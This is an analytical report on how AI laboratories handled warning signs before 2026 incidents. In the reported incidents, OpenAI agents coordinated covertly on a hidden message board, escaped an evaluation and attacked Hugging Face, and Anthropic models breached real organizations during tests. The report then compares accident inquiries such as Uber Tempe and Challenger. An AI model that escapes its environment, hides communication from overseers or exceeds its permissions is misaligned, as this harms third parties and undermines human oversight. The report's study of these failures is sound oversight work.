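The attack came about six and a half weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the June alert. The main news in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) is that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs.

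The June alert meets the first condition, because it reached people whose job was to respond to it. They found the message board. More than a week later, on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or how much the agents' messages mattered, according to OpenAI.

Stopping the evaluation would not have been hard. On 19 July responders began to shut it down less than six hours after the alert. Reading some of the messages the agents were leaving for one another, or asking other teams whether they had seen anything similar, would have taken less effort. The third condition is also met for 27 June, because the on-call staff considered stopping and advised against it. It is less clear who, if anyone, made a decision in May.

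OpenAI's responders, however, had a better excuse than Cedar's engineers, who wrote "grader error" without looking. The responders investigated and correctly traced the alert to the evaluation. They misjudged what the suspicious activity meant, but the evaluation was a test of hacking, so they would expect such activity, and it was natural to think "it's only the test."

An explanation like this is dangerous because it is usually right. Suppose that 49 in every 50 alerts from hacking tests are harmless. Staff who let every evaluation run will have little reason to doubt their judgment until a harmful one comes. If stopping an evaluation loses a day's work and an escape does as much damage as losing 1,000 days, they should stop every time, because they would lose only 50 days for each escape they prevented. But an on-call engineer can see the lost day more easily than the escape, so it seems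 unwise to leave the decision to her.

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and some procedures for notifying people. But in August it was still developing the "severity-based escalation triggers" that would define which kinds of behaviour staff have to report upward, including unauthorized coordination between agents. It was also still clarifying who could decide to pause an activity. So on 27 June the on-call staff apparently had no specific rule requiring them to report a secret message board to their superiors. The lack of such a rule is a good rival explanation of what they did, and the best one available.

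The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the newspaper, executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that no extra security measures followed.

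If this is accurate, the case comes closer to meeting the fourth condition, since someone had pointed out a weakness in monitoring before staff let the agents keep running. As at Cedar, a release date seems to have hindered investigation.

The evidence is incomplete, however. The reporters saw the emails, but the claim that nothing changed comes from the employees. OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright. A general worry about monitoring is weaker evidence than a warning about a particular group of agents. Executives at a large company probably receive many warnings, and after any accident one of them will seem to have predicted it. It would help to know what the two employees asked for, what resources it would have required, and how many similar requests the executives granted that spring.

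In June, OpenAI had not stopped an evaluation despite a sign of trouble, but in September one led it to pause a great deal of work. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead connected the pause with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

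European law might not have helped. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, including the duty to report serious incidents, begin when a company puts a model on the market. The research model that did most of the damage was never on the market. Legislators could close this gap, without mentioning anyone's character, by covering models that a company uses only internally.

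### What the outside investigators could judge

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to study what its agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains many pages about the agents' reasoning and almost nothing about the judgment of OpenAI's staff.

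*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the questions that the agreement put out of scope, including how effective OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were. The agreed period began on 26 June, so it included the alert of 27 June. But the researchers were there to study the agents and did not assess the decision to let the evaluation continue. Neither side can therefore cite them on whether that decision was reasonable.

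METR praises OpenAI for sharing data and answering questions. It also admits in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stands by its findings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the company removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The footnote is a good example of disclosing a limitation because it shows readers which parts to trust less. They should probably give little weight to METR's praise and more to its findings about the agents.

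OpenAI first offered the researchers two days in its offices. After they raised questions about the data, the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's Ajeya Cotra explains that the researchers learned only on the last day how the agents had organized themselves. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, since two days would have produced a seriously incomplete account. But the researchers' understanding depended on the company's willingness to let them return.

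The investigators also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, and had to give much of the reading to AI models. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that these models were "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed them. Jackson and Ford (2026) add in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the incident. A reader that accepts the agents' explanations will tend to miss what the agents wanted to hide, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

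Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks the investigation may have left out the most important part. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, mostly after the agreed period. Jackson and Ford accept that OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for the limits, given the size of the task and the short time. They object that the company that built the model and let it escape also chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

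Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies sharing anything he shouldn't have. Korbak, who was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that his managers gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job".

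OpenAI's and the researchers' accounts of the dismissals are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals reveal little about how it investigates its models. If the researchers are right, the company punished people for helping outsiders learn about an accident, which would be direct evidence of a habit of obstructing the sharing of knowledge. Outsiders can't tell which account is true while the reasons for the dismissals remain private.

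The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on the answer, because people who believe talking to METR is risky will do it less. OpenAI says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations and still intends to bring in outside evaluators, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. An assessor could check this fairly easily by finding out who has replaced Korbak and whether METR still gets answers as full and quick as it did in August.

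### The breaches at Anthropic

The New York Times reports that by the end of September, Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, had revealed that their AI systems had left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during evaluations dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The evaluations had faulty settings, and one of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

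The faulty settings probably help explain why nobody noticed for so long. If engineers believe every target in a hacking test is a dummy, a successful break-in looks like a high score, much as Elm's 212 odd refusals looked like passes. A check could have been as simple as comparing the addresses the models contacted with a list of permitted targets, but someone would have had to think of doing it.

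The first condition is difficult to apply here. The evidence was presumably in Anthropic's logs from April, but it may not have reached anyone who should have acted on it, so outside evidence matters too. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's disclosure came nine days later. If the news led Anthropic to search its old evaluations, it treated a rival's accident as evidence about itself, as a careful inquirer would. If somebody at Anthropic had known about the breaches since the spring, the nine-day gap is little evidence of care. The assessor should therefore ask Anthropic when a member of staff first suspected that a target was real.

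An honest mistake in setting up the tests best explains the public facts. Three breaches over several months show that Anthropic's monitoring was poor. They don't show that anyone dismissed a warning, so the case is weaker evidence of a vice than OpenAI's decision of 27 June.

Jackson and Ford criticized Anthropic in late August for failing to respond when OpenAI announced a brief pause in training. A few days later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and had also paused the riskier of its simulated training environments for several weeks. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). The date of that incident matters more than the date of the announcement. If it happened before the July disclosure, Anthropic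 was still finding past incidents in its records. If it happened afterwards, it would count towards the fourth condition, because the company had already been warned.

### A release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says that the company dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. MK.ru's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), a Russian article that draws on the Guardian, calls this a postponement and says that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese article based on the New York Times, says that OpenAI will not release the model. The difference affects how much OpenAI gave up, because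 a postponed model may need only a small repair.

Staff saw a worrying result, as they had in April 2025, but this time the company acted on it before the launch, even though the release was only weeks away and it had something to lose. After the GPT-4o update, it had promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, and it seems to have kept that promise here.

The best rival explanation is that almost any company would have done the same in September 2026. The Next Web reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 states had told it to preserve its documents. Another escape would have been a disaster for a company in that position, even one whose managers cared only about its reputation.

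To estimate roughly how much this weakens the evidence, suppose that a careful laboratory would hold back a model like this nine times in ten, and a careless one twice in ten in a normal year. An assessor who starts out undecided should then be about 82 per cent confident that a laboratory is careful if it holds back such a model. If public pressure makes the careless laboratory hold back seven times in ten, her confidence should rise only to about 56 per cent. She would learn more from a model that the laboratory held back when no one outside was watching, but she would need its internal records to find out about it.

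The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra also resembled the one that had just embarrassed OpenAI, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone far beyond their assigned tasks. A company can learn to look for the hazard that hurt it last time without getting better at noticing new ones. If OpenAI delayed a model because of an oddity that had never been in the news, that would be stronger evidence of a lasting virtue.

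### Haste, hindsight or culture

OpenAI's own judgment of the Hugging Face case is mild. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote its statement that, "with the benefit of hindsight", "some early signals identified in this report could have ...". The caveat is reasonable, since people who know the outcome tend to overrate how clear the signs were. But the staff who saw the alert on 27 June could tell without hindsight that agents were communicating without permission, even if they could not know how badly this would end.

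The blogger TheZvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed by how little OpenAI reflected on its decisions and safety culture in its report. OpenAI limited the report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, which partly answers the criticism. That answer will be good if OpenAI publishes the review and explains why the on-call staff thought it was safe to continue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report also omitted the exact instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents.

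David Robinson resigned from OpenAI shortly before October. He had led the writing of its safety reports and, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, had overseen them for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed OpenAI's culture, arguing that the company rushes from one launch to the next without enough care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that the moment requires "a degree of humility that isn't natural" for people whose extreme confidence has made them successful. According to MK.ru, he also wrote that people should look deeper than particular rules or new laws and talk about company culture. His argument is very close to the case for character-based standards, and he spent years producing the documents that testing rules require.

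Robinson particularly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. The GPT-4o update shows why the method appeals to engineers, since users found in a weekend what the company's checks had missed and the company could restore the old model. Even so, people who had acted on the model's flattery could not necessarily undo what they had done. The method works much worse for agents that attack other people's computers. Shutting down OpenAI's evaluation did not return the data its agents had taken from Hugging Face.

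Critics disagree about whether the problem is specific to OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, told The New York Times that in some sense it was, because of very bad security and sloppy training, though he thinks other companies are not much better. Robinson considers incidents like the one at Hugging Face typical of the industry. If he is right, his argument about culture is harder to make, because the pressure all laboratories face would explain their behavior at least as well as the character of any one of them. A regulator would then do better to reduce that pressure than to rank the laboratories.

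Incident counts don't show which laboratory is more careless, because one that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than an equally careless one that doesn't. OpenAI has the most known cases, but it has also been reviewing its agents' past activity and, according to the Guardian's reporting in MK.ru, has notified more than 100 organizations. An assessor could compare the companies more fairly by giving each the same task, such as rereading a thousand randomly chosen transcripts of its agents from the spring, and asking an outsider to reread some of them too.

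OpenAI's answer to Robinson is that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The pause in September and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra support this, but the emails in the spring count against it if the newspaper's account is right. Robinson's charge and OpenAI's reply are both about what happens when caution conflicts with the schedule, so both would be easier to judge with a list of each time OpenAI's staff asked for more time to investigate a model and whether they got it.

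## Accident investigations that blamed an organization's culture

The outsiders who studied OpenAI's agents had agreed not to judge how well the company handled its warnings. Investigators of accidents in other industries have often had a wider remit. They have interviewed staff, read internal records and asked why an organization did not know about a danger, or why it carried on despite knowing.

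### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber's case is the closest to that of an AI laboratory, because the company was testing software whose behaviour its engineers could not fully predict. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing with its own self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

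The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, which its designers had not allowed for. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path.

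Uber's self-driving system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, and not to brake hard if a collision had become unavoidable. They had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during tests, because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

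People at Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk, but the company's software could not anticipate it. Trainers had operators practise with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

Uber could also check whether its operators were using their phones, because each car had a camera facing the driver's seat. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber recorded checks only when supervisors found an offence, so nobody could tell whether those 18 cases came from 20 checks or 2,000, or how common phone use was.

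The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had recently received a reward for her performance. While the car was moving on the fatal trip, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards her phone. A supervisor who checked the recording at five random moments when the car was moving would have had about an 87 per cent chance of seeing her do this at least once (1 − 0.66⁵). Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed a recording of her. About five months before the crash, the company had removed the second operator from its cars, which let it run more of them.

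The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against operators' complacency as contributing factors, and called them all consequences of an "inadequate safety culture". People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, so making the machine more reliable can make their supervision worse. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was responsible for safety despite having no experience in safety management.

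The website Visual Expert objects that the board's "probable cause" mentions only the operator. That is a fair criticism of the statement, but the board's regulations forbid it from assigning blame, and 11 of its 19 findings concern Uber.

Most of the conditions for calling an organization vicious seem to hold here. Staff had evidence of both dangers, watching a few recordings would have taken little time, and supervisors kept checking only after reports even though they kept catching offenders. The best rival explanation is a lack of rules. Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested with a person in the car. Pennsylvania officials, partly in response to the crash, wrote guidance that calls for a second operator or extra training above 25 mph. Uber had been testing at up to 45 mph with one operator, so a rule like that might have saved the woman's life.

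However, Uber already had rules against phone use and seldom checked whether operators obeyed them. Its policy was also to test operators for drugs, but it had never tested this operator, even after the crash. Investigators found that drugs played no part in her conduct but still counted the missed testing as evidence of a poor culture. This inference is reasonable because a company that neglects one safety policy probably neglects others, although a search of any company of 1,000 people would find some neglected policies.

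After the crash, Uber commissioned an outside review, set up a safety department and went back to using two operators. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported in August 2020 that Uber had promised to publish more safety information. Uber expected to finish its new system for managing risk by 2024, but it agreed to sell its self-driving division in December 2020, so nobody can tell whether it would have kept up its new practices.

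### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Uber's supervisors mostly did not look. NASA's engineers looked at the same fault repeatedly, and each time found a reason to accept it.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, showed on television that the rubber lost its springiness in iced water. But some engineers had known for years that the joint was faulty. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how they and their managers came to accept the fault.

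The joint's designers had intended that no hot gas would touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They identified a plausible cause and showed in tests that a ring could lose considerably more rubber and still seal. They recorded the erosion as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. Erosion on later flights no longer surprised them, and they asked whether it was worse than before. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, they found soot behind a first ring but reasoned that the second ring would hold. That April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. Managers then formally restricted launches, but they waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

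Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. People see a sign of danger, acknowledge it officially, review the evidence, decide the risk is acceptable, and go ahead. If nothing terrible happens, the decision becomes a precedent. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the O-rings to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong and gave no basis for calculating a margin of safety.

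The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what past disasters can teach AI developers, treats the case as an extreme example of an organization in which people could object but could not change the decision.

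Vaughan's account makes it harder to describe NASA's failure as a vice. She argues that the managers were not knowingly gambling with lives and that they largely followed their own rules. Their reviews look fairly conscientious one at a time, and the fault appears only when someone reads them in sequence. An AI company could make the same mistake under a rule that lets it release a model if it misbehaves no more than twice as often as the previous one. If its first model misbehaves in 1 test in 10,000, the rate could reach 32 in 10,000 after five more releases without breaking the rule. A good inquirer would compare each result with the rate the company originally thought acceptable, and ask why the rate keeps rising.

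### The London Whale

Banks try to limit their traders' risks by measuring them, which helps only if they measure honestly. In early 2012, a JPMorgan Chase unit in London held such large bets on companies' creditworthiness that other traders nicknamed one of its staff the London Whale. The bank eventually lost about $6 billion on them.

The bank limited the unit's "value at risk", an estimate of the most it should lose on all but the worst few days. In January the unit exceeded the limit. The bank then adopted a new model it had been developing, which roughly halved the estimate, and the unit was back within its limit without having sold anything.

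JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that staff ran the new model by copying data between spreadsheets, and that one formula was wrong. It measured how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8 per cent, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5 per cent. The error made markets look half as volatile as they were.

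A US Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. In April the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, dismissed press reports about the trades as a "tempest in a teapot". Four weeks later he announced losses of $2 billion.

The case can be described as a failure of epistemic practice, meaning the routines by which an organization reaches well-founded judgments. JPMorgan had routines for reviewing new models, setting limits and recording breaches, but its staff seem to have lacked impartiality in Montmarquet's sense, because they questioned bad news more than good news. The bank could have run the old and new models side by side for three months and asked an independent team to explain why their results differed. AI developers face the same temptation to accept good news too easily whenever they replace an automated grader and the number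 of failures drops.

This account supports the functionalist view of organizational character, because it places the fault in how the bank worked, regardless of what any trader wanted. It also suggests rules, such as mandatory parallel runs, that a regulator could easily impose. But staff already had procedures for handling limit breaches, and a rule could not make them treat the three-hundredth breach as information about the trades.

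Kroll and colleagues describe something similar at Silicon Valley Bank. A stress test by the risk department showed that the bank's bonds would lose value if interest rates rose, and the department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

### What AI developers have not learned

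In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers try to make models safe by improving scores such as AUC, although safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines around a model. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how accurately a model sorts things into categories. The title refers to Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which criticised carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers. Kroll and colleagues set out six lessons from earlier disasters that they think the industry has not learned.

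| Lesson | Example from a disaster | What they see in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations underestimate risk. | NASA lost sight of the temperatures at which the shuttle could safely fly. | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety. |
| Incentives work against caution. | Boeing cut back safety work on the 737 MAX under commercial pressure. | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers cannot veto them. |
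| Constant haste uses up safety margins. | Soviet leaders hurried the building of nuclear plants before Chernobyl. | Companies say they are in a race and ship unfinished products. |
| Staff suppress bad news. | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a bad result. | Companies sideline research on harms or send it to their lawyers. |
| Safe parts do not make a safe whole. | Investigators of Chernobyl found no single broken part to blame. | Developers rely on filters and guard models. |
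| Organizations pass responsibility down. | Prosecutors charged Uber's operator with negligent homicide. | Companies expect a "human in the loop" to catch errors. |

The lessons about underestimated risk and suppressed news are the most directly epistemic. One example is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers were worried about racial bias, but they used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend less on healthcare than equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated their needs.

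Kroll and colleagues want organizations to counter the industry's optimism by employing "curmudgeons", people whose job is to attack safety claims and trace how a project could fail. One method is the assurance case, in which a developer states exactly what it claims about a system's safety, gives its evidence, and names who is responsible for challenging each claim. Another is the premortem, in which a team imagines before a launch that the project has already failed and writes down why. This lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

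A company can appoint a critic for show. In experiments, devil's advocates have little effect if their colleagues know they do not mean what they say. A useful critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions. It also helps if managers agree in advance which objections will stop a launch. Engineers who run large websites already do this with an "error budget". If a service has failed more often than its managers agreed to tolerate, the engineers can delay new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but at many companies they must then explain why in writing. The budget works because website failures are easy to count. A tester who thinks a model feels slightly off, as some of OpenAI's did in April 2025, has nothing to count, so managers would have to agree in advance to act on her judgment.

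Kroll and colleagues largely reject talk of individual fault. They think investigators should generally assume that people acted in good faith given what they knew, and favour "blameless" inquiries that aim to improve the system. They borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone like Uber's operator, who takes the blame when a larger system fails, as a car's bonnet absorbs a collision. They think bad decisions cause accidents only when the system's structure allows them to.

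Blameless inquiries help investigators learn what happened, because staff who expect punishment will hide mistakes. But a system's structure includes rules, budgets and incentives that particular managers chose and could have changed. Investigators who always assume good faith will miss the manager who did not care whether the risk model was right. A reasonable compromise would be to promise junior staff protection for anything they report, and still ask who knew about the problem and had the power to fix it.

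A company's culture may also be harder to change than its rules. The article warns managers not to think of culture as an operating system they can install. Appointing a critic does not by itself get an organization into the habit of listening to critics.

### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Accident investigators know the outcome of the events they study, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that this kind of knowledge distorts judgment. He gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told thought that outcome had been more likely than the others did, and they were mostly unaware that knowing it had affected them. This tendency is called hindsight bias.

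The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the sequence of events in Tempe was predictable apart from the exact time and place. It would have looked less predictable beforehand. In the previous 18 months, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its software in control. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and no test car had hit a pedestrian. An honest manager could have found those numbers reassuring. The software's failure to account for jaywalkers is better evidence against Uber, because anyone who had asked about it could have discovered it before the crash.

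Investigators also mostly study failures. The discussion on the eve of the Challenger launch shows how misleading this can be. Participants compared the temperatures of the seven earlier flights that had damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The danger of cold became visible only when the commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, but only three of the 20 at 66°F or above did.

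Investigating only the organizations that had accidents can't show how much a bad culture raises the risk. Suppose 1,000 companies test a risky technology, ten have accidents, and investigators find that nine of those ten had ignored warnings. If 80 per cent of the other 990 had also ignored warnings, doing so only about doubles the risk of an accident (9 in 801 against 1 in 199). If 20 per cent had, it multiplies the risk by about 34 (9 in 207 against 1 in 793). Inquiries into the ten accidents would report the same findings in both cases. Even in the second case, 198 of the 207 companies that ignored warnings had no accident, so a clean record is weak evidence of a good culture. Kroll and colleagues make a related point when they write that "one tail of error cannot be observed", meaning that a disaster proves something was wrong, but its absence does not prove that all was well.

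Investigators can also use "culture" as a name for whatever went wrong. If the accident is the only evidence of a bad culture, then culture cannot explain the accident. One safeguard is to ask whether an inspector could have reached the same verdict the day before. At Uber, an inspector could have noticed the missing safety department, the unwatched recordings and the neglected drug tests, so the verdict is not circular. But she could not have known how many equally disorganised companies would never kill anyone. The NTSB notes that safety culture has no single definition, which makes it easier for two inspectors to disagree.

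Case studies are still valuable. They can show that a particular failure is possible and how it happens. Vaughan's, for example, shows how diligent people can talk themselves into accepting a dangerous fault. They can also suggest what to look for elsewhere. But they cannot show how common a failure is, or how much a company's habits contribute to it. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have the same limits, and outsiders know less about them than about Tempe.

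*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that someone investigating an AI agent needs its activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it used. Current databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning. To judge the developer as well, an investigator would need its internal records of warnings and decisions.

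A proper comparison would assess laboratories before anyone knows which of them will have accidents, as nuclear inspectors do when they assess the culture of a plant that is running normally. Assessors could ask ten laboratories the same questions, read the same kinds of records at each, rank their cultures, and seal the ranking. Three years later, a second team that had not seen the ranking would search every laboratory's logs equally hard for incidents and near misses. If the three laboratories ranked worst also had the three worst records, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a random ranking would put those three last only once in 120 tries. Every laboratory would have to agree to both the assessment and the log search before it knew its rank.

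## Questionnaires, interviews and employee reviews

Assessors who wanted to rank ten laboratories before any accident would need questions to ask and documents to read. Researchers have given people questionnaires about their own epistemic vices, interviewed AI developers, counted the adjectives in employees' reviews, and classified the records of companies that regulators punished. None of these studies assessed how an AI laboratory investigates its models, so anyone applying these methods to a company like Cedar has to work out what they would detect and what they would miss.

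### A questionnaire about epistemic vice

Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin (2021), in *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale*, describe a questionnaire of ten statements. People rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their score is the average rating. Four statements concern indifference to the truth, such as "I am not particularly curious to learn new things". The other six concern rigidity, which the researchers understand as insensitivity to evidence once one has made up one's mind, such as "I tend to make decisions based on my gut feeling" and "I often have strong opinions about issues I don't know much about".

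The researchers started with five vices from the philosophical literature: closed-mindedness, sloppiness, obstinacy, apathy and diffidence, which here means avoiding embarrassment even if that means not learning something. After experts and ordinary readers had criticised their drafts, they put 40 statements to 799 American adults on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. They then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together. If people who trust their gut feelings usually also admit to overconfidence, the analysis puts both statements under one factor, a presumed underlying quality. Respondents who agreed with statements about closed-mindedness, sloppiness or obstinacy usually agreed with statements about the other two, so the researchers merged all three into rigidity. None of the ten statements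 in the final questionnaire is about diffidence, so it would miss a tester who keeps quiet for fear of looking stupid.

In a second survey, 998 American adults filled in the questionnaire and said whether they believed false claims, such as that adding pepper to meals prevents Covid-19. People with higher vice scores were much more likely to believe myths about Covid-19, conspiracy theories and fake news articles, and to claim knowledge of things that do not exist. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.76, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. *Epistemic vice predicts acceptance of COVID-19 misinformation* (2021), by the same three researchers, argues that political identity, education and other demographic factors explain only part of why people believe such claims.

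Correlations this strong are unusual in research on character, and careless answers may have inflated them. Half of the original 40 statements described a vice and half a virtue, such as "I want to understand things". The researchers kept only the vice statements. These had a correlation of 0.64 with belief in conspiracy theories, against 0.22 for the virtue statements, and the researchers took this difference as a sign of response bias. But with only vice statements left, someone who agrees with everything will get a high vice score and also seem to believe every myth.

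Suppose, using invented figures, that nine in ten respondents answer carefully. Their vice scores average 2.5 and their belief in myths averages 1.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the two are uncorrelated. If the remaining tenth tick 4 for everything, the correlation across all respondents would be about 0.4. Carelessness on this scale could explain a good part of a correlation of 0.7, but not all of it. The second survey included the false statement that the United States gained independence in 1912. The answers averaged 1.70, where 1 means "definitely false", so some people were either mistaken or not reading closely. Respondents with more formal education were also more inclined to believe the fake news, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

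An assessor would probably learn little by giving this questionnaire to a laboratory's engineers. Even an average member of the public tends to disagree strongly with "I do not much enjoy gaining knowledge", and nearly everyone with a research job would. The four statements on indifference therefore distinguish very indifferent people from everybody else, but could hardly distinguish Cedar's engineers from Ash's. Answers to the statements on rigidity vary more, but these statements concern opinions in general. A release manager may weigh every side of a political question and still never open a grading script. Cedar's engineers, who had been careful in earlier jobs, might well get excellent scores.

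### What people cannot report about themselves

Epistemic vices can also distort people's answers to questionnaires about them, which is mostly not a problem for questionnaires about diet or sleep. Cassam calls a vice "stealthy" if having it makes it harder to notice in oneself. Closed-minded people may be closed to the suggestion that they are closed-minded, and arrogant people may think their high opinion of themselves is accurate. Humble people can err in the other direction, because they notice more of their limitations and so have more to report. One of the ten statements is "I tend to be too confident in my opinions". A person who agrees gets a worse score, even though she has noticed a fault that a more arrogant colleague would deny.

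In a chapter for Alfano and colleagues, Meyer argues that this makes such vices difficult but not impossible to detect. Researchers do not usually ask people whether they are closed-minded. They ask about typical attitudes, and a closed-minded person may readily agree that a stable worldview matters more than an open mind because he sees nothing wrong with that. The correlations with false beliefs support Meyer, since scores that contained no information could not predict anything. But Meyer warns against using such scores to decide which vice matters most. If indifference predicts errors better than rigidity does, that may be because indifferent people know themselves better.

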